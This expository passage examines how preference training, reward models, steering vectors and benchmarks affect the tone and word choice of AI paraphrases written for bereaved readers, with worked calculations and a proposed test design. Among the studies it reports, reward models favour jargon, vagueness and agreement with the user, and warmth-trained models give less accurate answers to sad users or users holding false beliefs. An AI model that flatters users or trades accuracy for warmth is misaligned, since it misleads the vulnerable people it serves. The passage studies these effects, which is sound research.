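The KL divergence measures how far the tuned model's probabilities, $\pi$, differ from the starting model's, $\pi_0$. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The probabilities that best satisfy this aim are:

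$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x, y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is an answer, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Tuning multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

The reason is easiest to see with only two possible answers. Suppose the model starts by giving answer $a$ with probability $q$ and ends by giving it with probability $p$. Setting the derivative of the aim to zero gives:

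$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \ln\frac{q}{1-q} + \frac{r_a - r_b}{\beta}$$

The odds of $a$ are therefore the starting odds times $e^{(r_a - r_b)/\beta}$. If the model started evenly split and $\beta$ were 1, it would end up giving each answer as often as raters chose it. A smaller $\beta$ exaggerates their preference. DPO aims at the same probabilities, using as its reward $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one.

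### A slight preference, multiplied

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested whether raters' tastes could explain why language models overuse certain words. They had two versions of a small Llama model continue 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. Only one version had received preference training, and it used "nuanced" more than 80 times as often as the other and "underscore" about 29 times as often. The versions also differed in other training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference training.

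The researchers therefore tested people's preferences directly. They generated many versions of the same abstracts and selected 30 pairs of about equal length, in which one version had many of the favoured words and the other had few. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa because technology companies often hire raters in the Global South. After excluding careless participants and hasty answers, they had 4,039 ratings. Raters chose the version with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time.

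By the Bradley-Terry formula, that is a reward gap of about 0.096:

$$\ln\frac{0.524}{0.476} \approx 0.096 \qquad e^{0.096/0.1} \approx 2.6 \qquad e^{0.096/0.05} \approx 6.8$$

With $\beta$ at 0.1, a common setting, tuning would multiply the odds of the word-rich version by about 2.6, so a model that began by writing each version half the time would then write the word-rich one 72% of the time. With $\beta$ at 0.05, tuning would multiply the odds by about 6.8, and the same model would write the word-rich version 87% of the time. These figures are illustrative and were not measured on a real model.

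The same arithmetic applies to the invented probabilities for the word after "My father". Suppose raters had the same slight preference for "passed" over both "died" and "expired", and no preference between the last two.

| Next word | Before tuning | After tuning, β = 0.1 | After tuning, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| passed | 67% | 84% | 93% |
| died | 24% | 12% | 5% |
| expired | 9% | 4% | 2% |

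Preference training can make a model rarely use a good word because raters slightly prefer another. It makes "expired" rarer, which is an improvement, but it also makes "died" rarer, although raters would have preferred "died" to "passed" almost half the time.

In practice, training usually stops before it reaches the ideal probabilities, and the reward model only approximates the raters' preferences. The reward also applies to the whole answer. Juzek and Ward's versions were about 100 words long and differed in many words, so 2.6 is not the multiplier for a single favoured word.

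The 52.4% is also less certain than it looks. In Juzek and Ward's main test, the probability of such a result by chance is below 1%, but the test treats every rating as independent, although each person rated up to 20 pairs. Their second analysis allows for differences between people and between pairs, but its support looks overwhelming only because it compares the 52.4% with zero instead of 50%. Its figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only about 1.5 standard errors from an even split. Chance would produce a difference that large about one time in eight.

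The word "nuanced" fits the explanation badly. When the word-rich version contained it, raters chose that version only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that "nuanced" may have stood out and put people off. Even so, its use rose the most although these raters seem to have disliked it, so slight preferences among raters are probably not the whole cause of overuse.

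### Where reward models differ from people

A reward model can also favour wording that people don't like. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had GPT-4o rewrite answers to exaggerate one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, the features correlated weakly and negatively with people's choices (−0.12), but positively with those of a strong reward model (+0.36).

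Jargon and vagueness resemble the errors that hurt distressed readers. In the study's example of jargon, "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure" became "Physical activity facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis", the same kind of change that produces "distressing relationship dissolution". A condolence becomes vague when "Sundays must be awful now that he doesn't ring" is paraphrased as "Sundays must be a difficult time". For both features, the preferences of the four reward models in the study differed from those of most people on more than half of the pairs, which is worse than chance.

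The training data may explain how this happens. In that data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, raters chose the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. They may have been choosing expertise, which often comes with technical words. People liked jargon less when the researchers varied it and kept the rest of the answer much the same. The reward models had apparently learned to give higher scores to jargon itself.

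In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) looked for biases in how reward models score single words. They had each of ten models score every word and word fragment in its vocabulary as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They repeated this with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest". Common words tended to score higher than rare ones, which the researchers compare to people's preference for the familiar.

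Positive words are more common in English, so the researchers adjusted for sentiment. The bias towards common words then remained significant in two of the ten models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". This bias could sometimes improve tone, since it would favour "died" over "expired". But it would also favour "sad" over "bereft", and "bereft" might be the better word for a widower. It doesn't explain the overuse of "nuanced" or "underscore", which are fairly rare words.

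A reward model may also give a word a low score because the word is associated with death. One model ranked "pathologist" among the worst answers to the "greatest thing" question, close to "killers" and "massacres", although most words would also be strange answers. Christian and colleagues similarly suggest that some words for minority groups score low because they appear too often in answers that raters rejected as unsafe. If "suicide" or "dead" score low for the same reason, tuning could make a language model less likely to name a danger that it should name. This is speculative, and scores for one-word replies are weak evidence of how a reward model would score a whole condolence.

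### Why raters may reward warmth that mourners dislike

A reward model that matched its raters' preferences perfectly could still favor the wrong tone for grief. Suppose a rater compares two condolences written to a woman whose father has died. One says that his "beautiful spirit will live on in every heart he touched", and the other says "I'm so sorry. He always saved me a seat." The rater never met the father and may have dozens more pairs to read, so the first message may seem to have more feeling. The daughter may prefer the second, because she remembers the seat and may already have received several cards about his spirit that week.

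An invented calculation shows how her opinion gets lost. Say that 95% of raters are not bereaved and choose the effusive message 60% of the time, while the other 5% are bereaved and choose it only 10% of the time:

$$0.95 \times 0.60 + 0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.575$$

Overall, raters prefer the effusive message 57.5% of the time, so the reward model scores it about 0.30 higher. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, tuning would multiply the odds of the effusive message by about 20, and a model that began evenly split would write it about 95% of the time. This would happen even though the bereaved raters strongly disliked the message and the others liked it only mildly.

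Telling raters that the reader is bereaved would help only if they could imagine what a bereaved reader would want. Some can, such as the annotators in Almajed and ALdayel's study, who were not chosen for having lost anybody but mostly preferred human replies to the model's when a post was severe. However, they were trained to look for dismissive and minimising wording, and a rater asked only "Which is better?" does not have that guidance.

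Developers could recruit bereaved raters, although reading dozens of condolences might distress them. These raters would also disagree: one mourner may want to hear that her father is at peace, while another may find that intolerable. Combining their ratings into a single score would still favour the more common view. Raters' general preference for polished sympathy may also contribute to the formal, empathetic style that models use when rewriting people's emails.

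### What preference training can correct

Preference training should work best on wording that nearly everybody dislikes. One of the reward models that Christian and colleagues tested gave many of its lowest scores to slurs, profanities and words for violence, so tuning with it would make such words rarer. This may partly explain why GPT-4o-mini's paraphrases removed so many slurs, although Ferrara and colleagues didn't compare the model with an untuned version.

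Preference training can also correct subtler faults if the training pairs target them. Bharadwaj and colleagues repaired their reward models by taking pairs in which neither answer showed a given fault and having GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. For jargon, each new pair contained the original preferred answer and a rejected one full of technical terms. Further training on these pairs taught the reward models not to give credit for jargon. The table shows how the repair changed the share of pairs on which the reward models disagreed with most people.

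| Feature | Change in disagreement |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | Down 22.8 percentage points |
| Jargon | Down 17.1 points |
| Length | Down 3.4 points |
| Agreement with the user | Up 3.8 points |
| List formatting | Up 4.7 points |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and a standard test of reward models showed almost no loss of quality. The repair overcorrected the two features that got worse, because the reward models had not been favouring them more than people did. Tone could be overcorrected in the same way. Preference pairs that always rejected "expired" might improve letters to families but make a model avoid the word in a nurse's notes. The researchers also didn't test whether a language model tuned with a repaired reward model would write better.

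### Pairs that teach a model to match the writer

A more careful set of pairs would reward a model for matching the person it is writing for. Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, tried this in October 2026 with dialects of English. They first measured how far ten families of open models adapt to a user at each stage of training. They wrote the same requests in several dialects, in informal and formal English, and in standard American English, then compared the replies:

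$$\text{Convergence} = \frac{D(\text{reply to dialect}) - D(\text{reply to standard})}{D(\text{request in dialect}) - D(\text{request in standard})}$$

$D$ is roughly the share of possible places where a dialect feature appears. A convergence of 1 means the replies differ as much as the requests did, and 0 means they don't differ at all. The researchers ignored phrases that a reply copied from the request.

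Preference training made models in all ten families match informal English less. In OLMo-2-7B, convergence with informal requests fell from 0.413 before these stages of training to 0.009 after DPO, while convergence with formal requests was still 0.141. In another comparison from the same study, the untuned model scored only 0.023 for informal requests, so the size of the fall depends heavily on how the researchers prompted it, but the direction was consistent. After DPO, these models still adapted somewhat to a formal letter but hardly at all to a casual message.

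The researchers then built three types of training pair so that the model would match tone again without caricaturing it. The last column of the table adds invented equivalents for a message about a grandmother.

| Who is writing | Preferred reply | Rejected reply | Equivalent for tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect speaker | About as much dialect as the user's | Standard English | "Gran was great fun" over "Grandmother had a delightful sense of humour" |
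| Dialect speaker | About as much dialect as the user's | Dialect in every sentence | "Gran was great fun" over "Gran was a proper legend, absolute banter" |
| Standard English speaker | Standard English | Dialect in every sentence | In a printed notice, "She was known for her humour" over "She was a right laugh" |

These pairs made up a third of the preference data for OLMo-2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. They raised convergence by 0.173 compared with a control on dialect features that the pairs had not included. Simpler pairs that only rewarded dialect raised it by 0.043, and also made the model use dialect with people who had written in standard English. The new pairs caused almost no such misplaced dialect and did not detectably reduce how well the model followed instructions.

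The contrast between good and bad replies was essential, since training the model only to imitate the matching replies didn't change convergence. Leaving out the pairs for standard English speakers also barely changed it. Leaving out the pairs whose rejected reply used too much dialect raised convergence to 0.583 above the control, but the model then often used dialect even when users asked it not to.

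The method still failed three of the five criteria the researchers set in advance. Replies to speakers of African American English used the trained features only 17% as often as the users did. Users who asked for standard English still got some dialect. On the larger Qwen3-8B, convergence rose by only 0.017, just short of the required 0.02.

Dialect is also easier to measure than tone, because a program can check whether a reply uses "y'all" but can't yet determine how much sorrow a message should carry. Matching a writer's tone or dialect isn't always right, either. A reply to "I'm worthless" should not match the contempt, and Kou and colleagues say that speakers of a dialect should decide whether they want a model to use it.

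### What training for warmth costs

Preference training for empathy would ask raters to choose the more empathetic of two replies. Tuning would then favour whatever looked empathetic to the raters, which might be attention to what a mourner had said but could just as easily be a stock phrase such as "I'm so sorry for your loss". A model judge would cost less than human raters, but the judges in Badawi and colleagues' study scored empathy too generously to be a good source of training feedback.

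The best evidence on the downsides of warmth comes from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies. Almajed and ALdayel's small models seemed to minimise people's troubles more after this kind of training on emotional replies. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) studied how training for warmth affects accuracy in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. They rewrote 3,667 replies from real conversations with language models to be warmer while keeping the content, so their training data were paraphrases with a changed tone. They trained five models on these rewrites, including GPT-4o and a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

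The trained models wrote in a style more typical of friends than strangers. They also made more mistakes on four tests, which covered medical knowledge, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Their error rate rose by 7.43 percentage points on average, and by 8.6 points on the medical questions. The paper's abstract reports an increase of 10 to 30 points, which is more than the average for any of the four tests.

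The researchers then added personal remarks to the same questions. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

| What the user added | Extra errors |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.8 points |
| Sadness | 11.9 points |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 points |
| A false belief about the answer | 11 points |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

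The 6.8-point gap for plain questions is slightly below the overall 7.43 points because the two figures come from different statistical models. Sadness nearly doubled the gap, while anger and happiness made no significant difference. The warm models were therefore least reliable with some of the people most likely to want a warm reply. A message can combine sadness with a false belief, as when a mother writes that she is heartbroken and that her baby's slow heart rate is surely harmless.

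Warmth itself seems to cause the errors. When the researchers trained two of the models on cold versions of the same replies, error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower. The warm models mostly did as well as before on general tests of knowledge and mathematics, and refused harmful requests at similar rates. They wrote shorter replies, but controlling for length only reduced the average effect to 6.99 points. Prompting two of the models to be warm also caused errors, though fewer and less consistently.

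These were factual questions, and the models are now old. A paraphraser has the source text to keep it accurate, so it may lose less accuracy. But some rewrites already lose facts by softening them, as when "you usually end up dead" became "the outcomes are often heartbreaking". If training for warmth encourages this, it could make a hospital letter kinder but less accurate. A developer could reduce the risk by asking for warmth in the sentences around a diagnosis while keeping the diagnosis as the doctor wrote it.

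### Steering and tone settings

A developer can also change a model's register while it is writing, without retraining it. Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), in *A Universal Vibe?*, did this with Gemma-2-9B-IT, a Google model from 2024. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that broke the model's internal activity into 131,072 separate features. To find features connected with informal language, they compared sentences that used the same word literally and as slang, such as "a big fire in London" and "That movie was straight fire". They scored each feature by how much more often it was active in slang, so a feature active in 30% of slang uses and 10% of literal ones would score 0.2.

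Ten features ranked in the top 100 for English, Hebrew and Russian alike. The researchers averaged the directions these features represent into a single vector, $v$, and added a multiple of it to the model's internal state, $h$, at every step of writing:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ should make the text more informal, and a negative one more formal. The model completed "Yo, that party was..." with "a lot of fun. I met some interesting people" at the formal extreme and "LIT last night!" at the informal extreme.

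The researchers tried six values of $\alpha$ on 20 unfinished sentences in nine languages, six of which they had not used to find the features. The correlation between $\alpha$ and formality ranged from −0.33 in Georgian to −0.51 in Japanese, and was about as strong in English as in Japanese. Even at −0.51, $\alpha$ accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in formality, so it controls formality only loosely. The method was also better at making text informal than formal. GPT-4o-mini graded the results, and its scores correlated with people's at 0.62.

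Steering needs no raters, and a developer could choose a different strength for each message. But someone still has to decide which tone suits the message, and slang is a poor guide to plain or intimate writing. "Dad's dead. Funeral Friday." is informal but sounds nothing like "LIT last night!" The experiment used sentence completions, so it doesn't show whether a steered paraphrase would keep the original meaning.

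Rewriting tools offer simpler controls. The translation company DeepL lets developers set either a writing style, which changes the register, or a tone, such as diplomatic, but not both in the same request. Someone who wanted a message to her brother to be casual and gentle could specify only one and hope that the tool kept the other. The settings cover only some languages. For other languages, the tool returns an error or, if the developer has chosen the flexible version of the setting, uses its default style. A user who didn't know about the fallback might think she had received the tone she asked for.

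A tone setting makes the writer's choice explicit, unlike a request to "reword this". But it applies to the whole text, so a writer who wants only one sentence softened has to submit that sentence separately.

### From style rules to judgement

Companies also write down how their models should sound, as OpenAI does in the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. An earlier version, described in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, made "warm, empathetic, and helpful" the default conversational style and had a section on formatting and delivery. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It retired much of the detailed style guidance, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

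In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. In the spec, care now includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social and professional norms. A new subsection explains how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to work out what somebody wants.

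Considering context suits most tone errors, because few words are wrong everywhere. No short rule could allow "expired" in a nurse's notes, forbid it in a letter to the widow and still let a novelist use it. A model that considered the context might avoid copying the wording of hospital notes a woman had pasted into the chat when drafting a message to her aunt. Defaulting to a warm tone would not help it choose a verb for the death.

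Detailed rules still have advantages. Lists of prohibited words sharply reduced stigmatising language about addiction, and anyone can check whether a model has followed a list. Judgement is harder to check, and a model that learns it from raters who like effusive sympathy may judge tone no better than they do.

The change may also be smaller in practice than it sounds. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the versions similar both philosophically and practically. He also objected that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what a model should do in difficult cases. For tone, a more useful example would be the father who asks for help with a letter saying that his son "committed suicide". OpenAI would then have to say whether the model should leave his wording unchanged.

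## Which tests would catch a badly chosen word

Suppose a model rewords a hospital note for a widow and tells her that her husband "expired". Some published tests grade whole replies, some measure style across hundreds of texts, and a few change one word at a time. None of the tests described here covers paraphrases written for bereaved people, but their scoring rules show whether a word like "expired" would lower a model's score.

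### Tests that grade whole replies

OpenAI's HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations, each ending with a message that the model must answer. Physicians wrote a list of criteria for each conversation and gave each criterion between −10 and +10 points. A second model reads the reply and decides, one criterion at a time, whether the reply meets it. The score for the conversation is:

$$\text{Score} = \frac{\text{points for the criteria met}}{\text{total of the positive points}}$$

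*OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) lists five kinds of criterion. One is communication quality, which covers whether a reply is clear, well structured and suitably technical for its reader. "Expired" could fail such a criterion, but only if a physician had written one for that conversation. If the criteria required only the time of death and a number to ring, the letter would get full marks. *Guideline-grounded retrieval-augmented generation for ophthalmic clinical decision support* (2026) describes communication quality as whether the tone suits the audience, but the score still depends on the criteria the physicians wrote.

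Good communication scores are weak evidence about word choice. A medical assistant that Ravichandran and colleagues built scored 0.75 for communication on the 1,000 hardest HealthBench conversations. HealthBench also has a group of conversations that test whether a model adapts its language to laypeople and professionals. A small model described in *MedPsy* (2026) scored 79.33 out of 100 on this group and 55.33 on its hard conversations, but these scores also count criteria for accuracy and completeness.

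In *HealthBench-Psych*, Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) picked out the 610 conversations about mental health and tested 20 models on them. Kimi K2.6 (0.627), GPT-5.5 (0.624) and Claude Opus 5 (0.620) were statistically tied. Clinicians classified at most 18 of the 610 conversations as grief, so a model has few chances to make this mistake.

CounselBench asks models to answer people's questions about their mental health. Raters score each reply for qualities such as empathy, fit to the person's situation and harmful language. They also highlight the passages that support their ratings, so a rater who disliked the word "expired" could mark it. That would help a developer find the fault, but the highlights don't produce a score.

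"Expired" would probably not count as harmful language, which here means wording that dismisses, shames or stigmatises. Scores for avoiding such language also have little room to vary. *CARE-MH* (Sprigler, Zhao and Ding, 2026) compared CounselBench with two similar test sets and scored replies from all three on common scales. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the old model Llama 2 averaged 9.01 out of 10 for avoiding harmful language, though only 1.57 for overall quality. Several newer models averaged 10.00 for avoiding harmful language.

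A badly chosen word is more likely to lower the empathy score, but that score also depends on which model is the judge. When Sprigler and colleagues had newer GPT and Gemini models re-score old replies, the scores dropped, and some of the largest drops were in empathy. A developer who changed judges between two versions of a model could mistake such a drop for a change in tone.

*MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025) grades whole conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 plays one of 50 patients, the model under test plays the clinician, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores the transcript from 1 to 6 on five qualities. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the 12 models tested, averaging 3.83, but it scored only 3.11 on avoiding communication faults typical of AI, such as wordiness. Four of the 50 patients had lost a long-term partner through death or a break-up. The test leaves out patients in immediate danger.

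A MindEval transcript contains ten or so replies by the model, averaging more than ten sentences each, so "expired" would be one word in over a hundred sentences. Pombal and colleagues grade the whole transcript because a therapist's skill often becomes clear only over a session. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) similarly tells its judge to weigh the overall pattern instead of isolated responses. This is a sensible way to assess a counsellor, but the judge can easily overlook one bad word.

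In *LikeBench* (Rahman, Sun and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet plays a user and scores each reply separately from 1 to 5 on up to seven qualities. One of these covers register. It is called formality matching, and it means fitting the user's level of formality, slang and use of emoji. The paper reports averages of 4.04 for GPT-5, 3.81 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.45 for Qwen3. The researchers checked the scores against their own reading for only five of the 50 invented users.

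The formality scale compares the reply with the user's style, so the score might well fall if a widow wrote "my husband died" and the reply said "expired". But the person who asks for a rewrite is often not the person who will read it. If a doctor pasted in formal notes and asked for a letter to the widow, a letter that was just as formal could get a high score.

Even if a judge noticed the word, averaging would hide the penalty. The table shows a hypothetical case in which a judge marks down one reply for "expired". The HealthBench-Psych row also rests on the assumption that the physicians wrote a suitable criterion, worth 5 of 30 points.

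| Test | Deduction for the one reply | Fall in the model's average | Top model's lead over the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Psych | 5 of 30 points | 0.0003 | 0.003 |
| CounselBench, as scored in CARE-MH | 1 point out of 10 for empathy | 0.01 | 1.10 |
| MindEval | 1 point on one of the five qualities | 0.004 | 0.07 |
| LikeBench | 1 point for formality matching | 0.0004 | 0.23 |

A model that made the mistake in all 18 grief conversations would lose only about 0.005 on HealthBench-Psych, where the margin of error on the leading scores is about 0.02.

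### Tests that measure style in bulk

*How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* compares collections of texts. The researchers took human writing from five registers: spoken conversation, introductions to academic papers, how-to articles, short stories and BBC news. They described each situation to seven open models, which wrote texts of the same kind. A program counted Biber's 67 linguistic features in every text, so each text became a point in a 67-dimensional space.

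They measured the gap between the human points and the model's points with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It starts from a similarity score, $k$, which is 1 for two texts with identical features and approaches 0 as they grow further apart. MMD adds the average similarity among the human texts to the average similarity among the model's texts, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the two collections:

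$$\text{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i, x_j) + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(y_i, y_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i, y_j)$$

$$k(a, b) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert a - b \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_m$ are the human texts, $y_1$ to $y_n$ are the model's texts, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. Suppose the average similarity is 0.60 among the human texts, 0.70 among the model's and 0.55 between the two. The squared MMD is then 0.60 + 0.70 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.20. If the model's texts had the same mix of features as the human ones, the squared MMD would be close to 0.

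Two samples of 600 human texts from the same register rarely differed by more than about 0.0025. Every model differed from the human texts by more than that in every register. Qwen models came closest in conversation, stories and news, while Apertus 70B came closest in academic writing and how-to articles. All the models used longer words than people did.

As with Biber's dimensions, a single "expired" would hardly change the result, especially in a collection of 600 texts. The feature counts are also unreliable for texts much shorter than 400 words, as most condolences are. But if a hospital collected several hundred long letters to families, the method could show whether a model's versions were consistently stiffer than the ones staff wrote.

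Tint, Sagar and colleagues (2026), in *ExpressivityBench*, tested whether readers can recognise the style a model was aiming for. They give "cheap" and "affordable" as an example of words that differ in connotation, but the test scores whole texts. In the register task, a model writes text messages that are meant to sound either formal or casual, without using those labels. GPT-4o then guesses which was intended. The score is the mutual information between the intended style, $s$, and the guess, $\hat{s}$:

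$$I(s; \hat{s}) = \sum_{s, \hat{s}} p(s, \hat{s}) \log_2 \frac{p(s, \hat{s})}{p(s)\,p(\hat{s})}$$

With two equally common styles, a grader that always identifies the style correctly scores 1 bit, and one that guesses at random scores 0. A grader that was right 90% of the time for both styles would score about 0.53. Real text messages written by people scored 0.24, equivalent to the grader being right about 78% of the time. Dividing each model's score by the human score gives 1.05 for Llama 3.1, 1.00 for GPT-4.1, 0.82 for GPT-4o and 0.00 for Gemma 2.

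The word "expired" could raise this score because it makes a message more obviously formal, and the test doesn't measure whether formality is appropriate. Tint and colleagues see a similar problem with emotion. GPT-4o's poems scored 3.32 times as high as people's for conveying an emotion, but the researchers suggest that writing can become so expressive that it stops sounding natural. An effusive sympathy card might score higher on this measure than "I'm so sorry. He always saved me a seat."

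### Tests that isolate a word

The best template for a direct test comes from translation. DiscEvalMT gives a system two English sentences, a French translation of the first, and two possible translations of the second. In one item, both English sentences mention an "attack", and the French version of the first calls it "attaque". The system must choose between "attaque" and "assaut" for the second, and only "attaque" is consistent with the first translation. A companion item uses "assaut" in the first translation, which makes "assaut" the right answer.

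Since each word is right once and wrong once, a system can't pass by always preferring the same word. Ataee, Huart and Popescu-Belis (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models*, also showed every pair in both orders, in case a model favoured whichever option came first. They measured that bias as:

$$\text{Inconsistency} = \frac{|A_1 - A_2|}{A_1 + A_2}$$

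$A_1$ is the accuracy when the right answer comes first, and $A_2$ is the accuracy when it comes second. A model with accuracies of 90% and 70% would have an inconsistency of 0.125, and one that always chose the first option would have an inconsistency of 1. The best of the 12 models tested chose correctly about 90% of the time.

This test assesses word choice only for consistency, so it can't show whether a model recognises a cold word. Chiang and colleagues' test, which uses one-word changes, can't show this either, because it treats synonyms as harmless. But the same design would work for tone if the context specified a reader and an occasion.

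### What a direct test needs

A direct test needs a source text, because a paraphraser's choices depend partly on the original wording. It also needs a stated reader and occasion, since "expired" is normal in a nurse's notes but not in a condolence letter. The test needs minimal pairs, two versions that differ in only one word or phrase, so that any difference in how people judge them is due to that wording. The judges need to resemble the intended readers.

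Existing tests mostly use clinicians or models as judges. People with lived experience helped develop the scoring guide for *K-Bench* (2026), which covers high-risk mental health conversations, but clinical experts rated the transcripts. Bereaved people could also be raters. Each would need to read only one or two letters, which would be less upsetting than reading the dozens that preference training might require.

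The table sets out one invented item.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Source text | A ward note: "Pt expired 04:10 Sun. Wife notified by phone." |
| Reader and occasion | His widow, in a letter from the ward later that week |
| Version A | "As we told you on the phone, your husband died early on Sunday morning." |
| Version B | "As we told you on the phone, your husband expired early on Sunday morning." |
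| Control version | Version A with "in the early hours of Sunday" in place of "early on Sunday morning" |
| Judges | 180 people who have lost a husband, wife or partner, with 60 reading each version |
| Question | "Would any wording in this letter have upset you? If so, mark it." |

The widow already knows her husband is dead, so the two main versions differ in tone, not in how clearly they break the news. Each judge sees only one version, because seeing them side by side would draw attention to the verb. The control version shows how much the answers vary when the change shouldn't matter.

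Suppose that 3 of the 60 judges object to version A and 48 of the 60 object to version B. The difference is 80% − 5% = 75 percentage points, and its standard error is:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{60} + \frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{60}} \approx 0.059$$

The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 63 to 87 points, so 60 judges per version are more than enough to catch a word this bad. A subtler pair, such as "frustrated" and "annoyed", would need more judges.

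Testers can then use the item in two ways. In the easier task, they show the model versions A and B, in both orders, and ask which one the ward should send. In the harder task, they give it only the ward note and ask for a letter to the widow. The writing task matters more because a model might choose "died" when it sees both versions but still copy "expired" from the note into its letter. The testers would look up the model's wording in the judges' results and show any new wording to more judges.

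*HEART* (2026), a test of emotional support, makes its judges choose the better of two replies and doesn't allow ties. A tone test should allow ties, because two words are often equally good. For example, most clinicians would probably accept either "died" or "expired" in a handover report.

The full set of items also needs pairs in which the better word changes with the reader, as in DiscEvalMT. For example, "died" would be better for a six-year-old, while "passed away" might be better in a reply to an aunt who had used it herself. Without such pairs, a model could pass by avoiding a short list of words.

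### Why rare errors need many trials

A capable model may write "expired" to a widow only occasionally, so a short test could easily miss it. If the true error rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1 - p)^n = 0.05 \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

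| Trials with no errors | Highest compatible error rate |
|---|---|
| 18, the most grief conversations HealthBench-Psych could have | 15% |
| 50, the number of conversations in MindEval | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If a test of 300 letters finds no badly chosen words, the true rate of letters with one could still be about 1%. At that rate, a hospital group that sent 20,000 such letters a year might upset 200 families. If the true rate were one in a thousand, a test of 300 letters would find none about 74% of the time.

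Comparing two models takes even more trials. A tester would need about 2,300 letters from each model to have an 80% chance of telling a 1% error rate from a 2% error rate.

The trials also have to be independent. Asking for 300 letters based on the same note mostly shows how the model handles that note, and at a temperature of 0 it may produce the same letter every time. Suppose a tester uses 30 notes and asks for ten letters from each. If $m$ is the number of letters per note and $\rho$ is the correlation between letters from the same note, the effective number of trials is roughly:

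$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the 300 letters give about as much information as 55 independent ones, so the error rate could still be about 5% even if the test finds no errors. Using 300 different notes would be better.

A test also depends on how many errors the judge catches. If a model judge caught only half of the bad words, 300 letters without a flag would rule out rates above about 2%, not 1%. A model judge can also raise false alarms. In *JHealthBench-L*, a Japanese version of part of HealthBench, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) found that 7.3% of a model judge's verdicts changed when it graded again. At that rate, about 22 of 300 verdicts would change, far more than the three errors a tester might be looking for. People should therefore check the flagged letters and a sample of the others.

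### When readers disagree

Acceptable wording varies by culture and by person, so a test with one right answer may only measure agreement with the people who designed it. The hospital staff in Yangzhou who avoided the word "death" would have written a different answer key from an American guideline committee. Even experts on the same project disagree. In *COACH meets QUORUM* (2026), six experts rated the tone of health advice written by a language model, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.150, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. About a quarter of their written remarks concerned tone and language, including complaints that the advice was condescending, too direct or unsympathetic.

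Each language needs its own word pairs and its own judges, because a pair with one plain word and one cold one might lose that contrast in translation. Hisada and colleagues compared a machine translation of HealthBench's criteria with a version that Japanese physicians had adapted. The 18 models ranked in much the same order under both versions, but 17.7% of the verdicts on the modified criteria changed. Most of the adaptations concerned things like medicines and emergency numbers, but the same caution applies to tone.

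The objection is a good reason to drop the single right answer, but a test can do without one. It can record how many readers object to each wording and score a model by how often its letters would upset somebody. Suppose a model's letters to widows use three verbs at these invented rates:

| Wording | Share of the model's letters | Readers who object | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
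| died | 80% | 5% | 4.0% |
| passed away | 15% | 10% | 1.5% |
| expired | 5% | 80% | 4.0% |

The last column adds up to 9.5%, the share of letters a reader would object to. "Expired" appears in only one letter in 20 but accounts for over two-fifths of the objections. No model could score zero, because every wording draws some objections, but a model that always wrote "died" would score 5%. We can use these scores to show that "expired" is worse than "passed away" without having to decide whether "passed away" is wrong.

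This score is still an average, and a phrase that nobody minds in one community might upset 60% of readers in another. So the test should report results for each group. Each item should also name the reader's community if the writer would know it.

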